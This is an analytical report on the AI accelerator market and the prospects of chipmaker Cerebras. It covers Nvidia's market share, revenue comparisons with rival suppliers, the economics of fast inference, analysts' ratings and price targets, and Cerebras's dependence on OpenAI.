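The lowest figure comes from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who calculated in November that Nvidia's GPUs make up 39% of the computing infrastructure that leading AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy. 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) presents this as a fall from 83%, Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, but that figure covers past sales to all buyers, while the 39% covers future orders from a few companies that have tried hard to spread their orders across suppliers. The 39% is believable for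 those companies, since Nvidia had up to 10 of the 26.75 gigawatts, or 37%, in the agreements OpenAI had announced by January.

None of these estimates separates inference from training. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training deeper into inference, where its rivals see their best chance.

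Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November encouraged predictions that the company's market share would fall. 이 (2026) argued in *'AI 제국' 흔들리자… 자체칩 개발 속도 높이는 구글·아마존·MS* that the leadership gap would hasten a "multipolar" market as large customers speed up work on their own chips. Callosum's founder, Akarca, also expected Nvidia's share to shrink, but gradually and because specialised chips were gaining ground, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces smaller AI chip share as alternatives grow, Akarca says* (2026). Nvidia said its board expected no interruption to customer commitments or the product roadmap. Customers had started their own chip programmes well before Huang left, so his departure explains little about competition in 2026.

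### Cerebras among Nvidia's other rivals

Cerebras is far from being Nvidia's largest challenger by sales. The table converts each company's latest figure to an annual rate and compares it with Cerebras's core revenue.

| Supplier | Latest figure | Annual rate | Multiple of Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data centre | $107.6 billion in a quarter | $430 billion | 466 |
| Broadcom, AI chips | $56 billion expected in 2026 | $56 billion | 61 |
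| AMD, data centre | $6.7 billion in a quarter | $27 billion | 29 |
| Amazon, own chips | more than $25 billion a year | $25 billion | 27 |
| Cerebras, core revenue | $230.9 million in a quarter | $0.9 billion | 1 |

(The figures for Broadcom, AMD and Amazon date from July and August. AMD's includes ordinary server processors and Amazon's covers its whole chip business, so their sales of AI accelerators are smaller.)

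Google develops its accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with help from Broadcom. In 2026 it planned to release two versions at once for the first time, including one for fast inference that would compete directly with Cerebras. It has also begun letting customers use TPUs outside Google's own data centres, and has hired a second chip designer, Marvell, to help develop the chips.

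Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in July that sales of the company's own chips were more than doubling each year. Amazon still spends about a quarter of its capital budget on Nvidia. Amazon's Trainium accelerator competes with Cerebras for some work, but it also processes the prompts in the two companies' joint system. AMD is also both a competitor and a partner of Cerebras, with a 6-gigawatt order from OpenAI and a separate joint system with Cerebras.

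OpenAI's own chip may matter more to Cerebras than any of these. OpenAI developed the chip, called Jalapeno, with Broadcom and planned to start installing it in data centres late in 2026, at first only for inference. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said a new version would follow in 2028 and then one every year. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts, more than 13 times its order from Cerebras. Richard Ho, who runs chip development at OpenAI, described Jalapeno as a step towards "real full control over the entire infrastructure stack". If Jalapeno or a successor is fast enough for OpenAI's premium services, OpenAI will have less reason to take up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras.

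Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has arranged tens of billions of dollars in contracts for accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD. Cerebras has the technology to bid for such orders, but its agreement with OpenAI may prevent it from selling to some of the companies that place them.

Among start-ups, though, Cerebras is well ahead. Jon Peddie Research counts 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Mitesh Agrawal, who runs one of them, Positron, acknowledged in August that none of the start-ups following Cerebras had won a contract as large as its deal with OpenAI. He also argued that to count as a competitor of Nvidia, a company needs at least "a 10th of their revenue". In the table, only Broadcom meets that threshold, with 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and it does so by helping other companies make their chips. Cerebras's revenue would have to grow almost 47-fold to reach the threshold.

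### What fast tokens are worth

Cerebras does not need to match Nvidia's total sales if enough customers will pay extra for speed. SemiAnalysis already does. Xie and colleagues report that the firm's AI spending peaked at an annual rate of $10 million, and that 80% of its AI spending in April 2026 went on the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers stayed with the older, less capable model.

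That is strong evidence that some professionals value speed very highly, but fast mode's share of spending overstates its share of tokens. If the other 20% of the budget bought tokens at the standard Opus price, fast mode supplied only 40% of all tokens. SemiAnalysis is also an unusually heavy user with a professional interest in the subject.

The fast mode later slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, while standard mode stayed at around 40. The slowdown cut the time a user saved by paying the premium on a million tokens from 4.2 hours to 3.0.

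The prices of GPT-6 Astra give a value for each hour saved. At Vercel's measured speeds, Astra takes 5.9 hours to write a million tokens in Standard mode and 3.3 hours in Fast mode. Fast mode costs an extra $50, so the customer pays:

$50 ÷ 2.6 hours = about $19 for each hour saved

This excludes any extra charge for reading prompts. Even so, $19 is good value for a company whose programmer is waiting for the result, but a waste if an agent runs overnight and nobody reads the result until morning.

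Some users who want speed also send prompts that are too long for Cerebras. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents. The typical request was about 96,000 tokens long, and almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the limit on Cerebras's public service in May.

Citi's is the only published estimate of the total market from a named bank. In June, Citi valued the fast inference market at $130 billion and expected Cerebras to win 40% to 50% of it, according to *This New AI Stock Is Down 35% Since IPO* (Paul, 2026). That implies revenue of $52 billion to $65 billion for Cerebras, about three times the $19.7 billion that analysts on average forecast for 2030. Citi must be either looking beyond 2030 or much more optimistic than its peers.

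AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects the market for AI accelerators to reach $1.4 trillion by 2030. Citi's $130 billion is 9% of that, and one of Reuters' sources thought a tenth of OpenAI's inference would need hardware other than Nvidia's. These shares measure different things, so their similarity may be a coincidence. But both suggest that fast inference is a small part of the market, though still very large for a company of Cerebras's size.

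### A lasting second supplier

Analysts who recommend the shares expect Cerebras to keep a large part of that business. Bryson, who rated them "outperform" in June, considered the commitments from OpenAI and Amazon the best proof of the technology's value, because few buyers understand AI hardware better (quoted in Young and the Invested, 2026). Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley saw "a first-mover advantage against Nvidia" (Cherian, 2026, *Cerebras shares climb as Wall Street brokerages back AI chip strategy*). Barchart reported in July that the Japanese bank Mizuho also expected the wafer's speed to bring rapid growth.

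Cerebras's CS-4 doubles the speed each user gets from a wafer at about the same cost as the CS-3, according to Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*. In November, Moore wrote that the CS-4 was shipping and that its successor, the CS-5, was running models in tests, with production due in early summer 2027. 金融界's *Cerebras(CBRS.US)业绩及指引双双超预期* (2026) reported that Moore saw the agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft as recognition of the technology. Oracle's hardware orders were due to start shipping in the fourth quarter.

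The economic argument for Cerebras is that a wafer, unlike a GPU, can run fast without being limited to a few users at a time. Cerebras believes this makes its machines more cost-effective than GPUs at around 300 tokens a second per user, and that the advantage grows at higher speeds.

OpenAI casts doubt on that claim by running Astra's Ultrafast mode on Nvidia's GPUs at an estimated 376 tokens a second, a speed at which Cerebras says it has the advantage. The claim could still be right if OpenAI chose GPUs because too few Cerebras machines were working. But if it chose them because they cost less, Cerebras's advantage starts at a higher speed, which fewer customers probably need.

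Bryson's argument is also incomplete, because the orders from his two expert buyers show only that Cerebras had the best fast hardware available to them when they signed, not that it will keep its lead. Both buyers are developing their own inference chips, and OpenAI received shares along with its computing power.

The brokers' ratings add little independent support. At least nine firms began covering the shares with favourable ratings on 8 June, 25 days after the listing and the first day the rules allowed underwriters to publish research. According to Cherian, these firms included Morgan Stanley, Citi, Barclays and UBS, which had managed the share sale.

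| Date in 2026 | Analyst | Rating | Price target | Latest closing price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Atif Malik, Citi | buy | $340 | $201 |
| 8 June | Bryson | outperform | $270 | $201 |
| 8 June | Joseph Moore, Morgan Stanley | overweight | $250 | $201 |
| 13 November | Joseph Moore, Morgan Stanley | overweight | $178 | $98 |

Moore cut his target by 29% between June and November, while the share price halved. The gain he predicted therefore rose from 24% to 82%, even though he had become more cautious about the company. On 1 December the shares traded at about $119, still well below every target in the table.

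### A specialist in a small part of the market

Three days before Cerebras shares began trading, Ben Thompson argued in his newsletter that the company would be useful but confined to a fairly small market. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) distinguishes "answer inference", in which a person waits for a reply, from "agentic inference", in which computers carry out tasks for other computers. Speed matters for answer inference, but Thompson expects memory to matter more for agentic inference, because an agent needs a long record of what it has done and no person is waiting. Slower, cheaper memory would then be good enough. He considers coding a temporary market for fast chips because he expects programmers to eventually stop supervising each step, but voice assistants and wearable devices would remain a market for them.

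Thompson expects agentic inference to become by far the larger market, because it is not limited by the number of people or their working hours. This would threaten Nvidia as well, since customers would have less reason to pay for its fast memory and networking.

Max Kan of SemiAnalysis expects general-purpose chips to handle most tokens, with Cerebras and Groq serving customers who pay high prices for quick responses, according to theCUBE's *Max Kan, SemiAnalysis*. TensorFeed reported in May that the broker D.A. Davidson had called Cerebras's product "niche-y".

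Nvidia's systems offer more memory for the money than Cerebras's. In an example by Xie and colleagues, running DeepSeek V4, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, takes about 24 Cerebras systems. They calculate that the same money would buy five Nvidia GB300 racks, which would hold 100 terabytes of HBM in total, compared with about one terabyte of memory on the Cerebras wafers. The GPUs could therefore keep far more users' conversations in memory, though each user would wait longer.

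Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer TSMC delivers is usable, thanks to the spare cores. This weakens one part of Thompson's case, that the wafer's price is high largely because working wafers are hard to make. A wafer costs about $20,000, less than a twentieth of the $450,000 that Xie and colleagues estimate for the parts of a complete system and its supporting server. Custom masks for each batch, power delivery and cooling add much of the rest. Cerebras is more likely to reduce some of those costs than to make a flawless wafer.

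Thompson also wrote before August, when OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the wafers and showed that Cerebras can run a large model. His prediction about agents is harder to test so early. Agents work through many steps in sequence, so faster tokens let them finish sooner even when nobody is watching. That speed is worth paying for when the next step depends on the result, as with the experiments that OpenAI's researchers hoped to repeat several times a day. It matters little for routine work due the next morning, and Thompson may well be right that most of the volume will be routine.

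Cerebras could still grow substantially as a specialist. One percent of the $1.4 trillion that Su expects would be $14 billion, about 15 times Cerebras's forecast revenue for 2026. Thompson's view is a stronger argument against Cerebras replacing Nvidia than against Cerebras becoming a much larger company.

### A company dependent on OpenAI and on Nvidia's pace

Even analysts who admire Cerebras's wafer-scale chip worry about how closely the company is tied to OpenAI. Xie and colleagues pointed out in May that OpenAI was its secured lender, its largest warrant holder and the source of almost all its backlog. Trouble with OpenAI would therefore affect Cerebras's borrowing, shareholder base and revenue at the same time.

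Once all 750 megawatts are running, OpenAI will owe Cerebras between $5.0 billion and $6.7 billion a year at the contract's average price. That is 38% to 51% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and it covers only a small part of the capacity OpenAI has ordered. OpenAI can afford it only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it. If OpenAI runs short of money, the take-or-pay terms will give Cerebras limited protection. Cerebras could rent the machines to others, but demand for AI computing would probably have weakened generally by then.

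New customers are the best answer to this worry. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft can all pay, and Oracle is already taking hardware. But none of them has publicly committed to spending enough to replace OpenAI. According to Wheatley, Feldman acknowledged that in November a significant part of the backlog still came from the OpenAI deal.

Cerebras also depends on Nvidia not catching up, and the physical limits of SRAM make it harder for Cerebras to stay ahead. Its first wafer held 18 GB of SRAM, the second 40 GB and the third 44 GB. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking with newer manufacturing processes, so a future wafer can hold more only if Cerebras reduces the area used for computing or bonds another wafer on top. Xie and colleagues consider bonding very difficult at this scale. Nvidia's Groq-based chips are much smaller, and a later version is due to have extra SRAM stacked on top.

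Nvidia can also outspend Cerebras on supplies. Kunjan Sobhani, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, argued in August that Nvidia's size makes it harder for smaller rivals to secure enough manufacturing capacity. This has not yet held Cerebras back, because Cerebras is short of data centres rather than chips, and the CS-4 made the wafer faster without adding memory.

In June, according to Paul, Feldman said Cerebras was working with several data centre suppliers but not with Nvidia. The joint system that the two companies announced on 1 December makes their rivalry less direct, because Nvidia now earns money when a customer uses its GPUs to process prompts for Cerebras's wafers. Nvidia would earn more by selling the customer the chips for both stages, so it still has a strong reason to improve its own fast chips.

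Some investors are betting that Cerebras's share price will fall. Short interest, which measures shares investors have borrowed and sold in the hope of buying them back for less, was 19.8% in November, according to Basis Report's *Cerebras Systems Surges 17% on Microsoft Deal*. That is high, although some short sellers are only hedging other positions.

Moore still recommends the shares, but he takes this risk seriously in his November note. He found the results strong, with an adjusted gross margin of 41%, above the 39.2% the market expected, but he was concerned that capacity for Cerebras's largest customer was late. He had expected the first of it to be fully running in early 2027, but now expects most of the new capacity to come online from the middle of that year.

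Cerebras has 700 megawatts under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, up from 600 in August, and expects to catch up with its contractual schedule in the second half of that year. Moore forecasts that about 500 megawatts of cloud capacity will be operating by then, more than ten times what OpenAI appeared to be using in the third quarter of 2026. Losing part of the order would cost Cerebras far more than compensation for the delays, which he estimates will reduce the backlog by $600 million to $900 million, or about 3%.

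His target of $178 values Cerebras at eight times its expected 2028 revenue after warrant costs. If capacity opens early and hardware sells better than expected, he thinks the shares could reach $330. If delays continue, machines stand idle and hardware demand is weak, he values them at $40.
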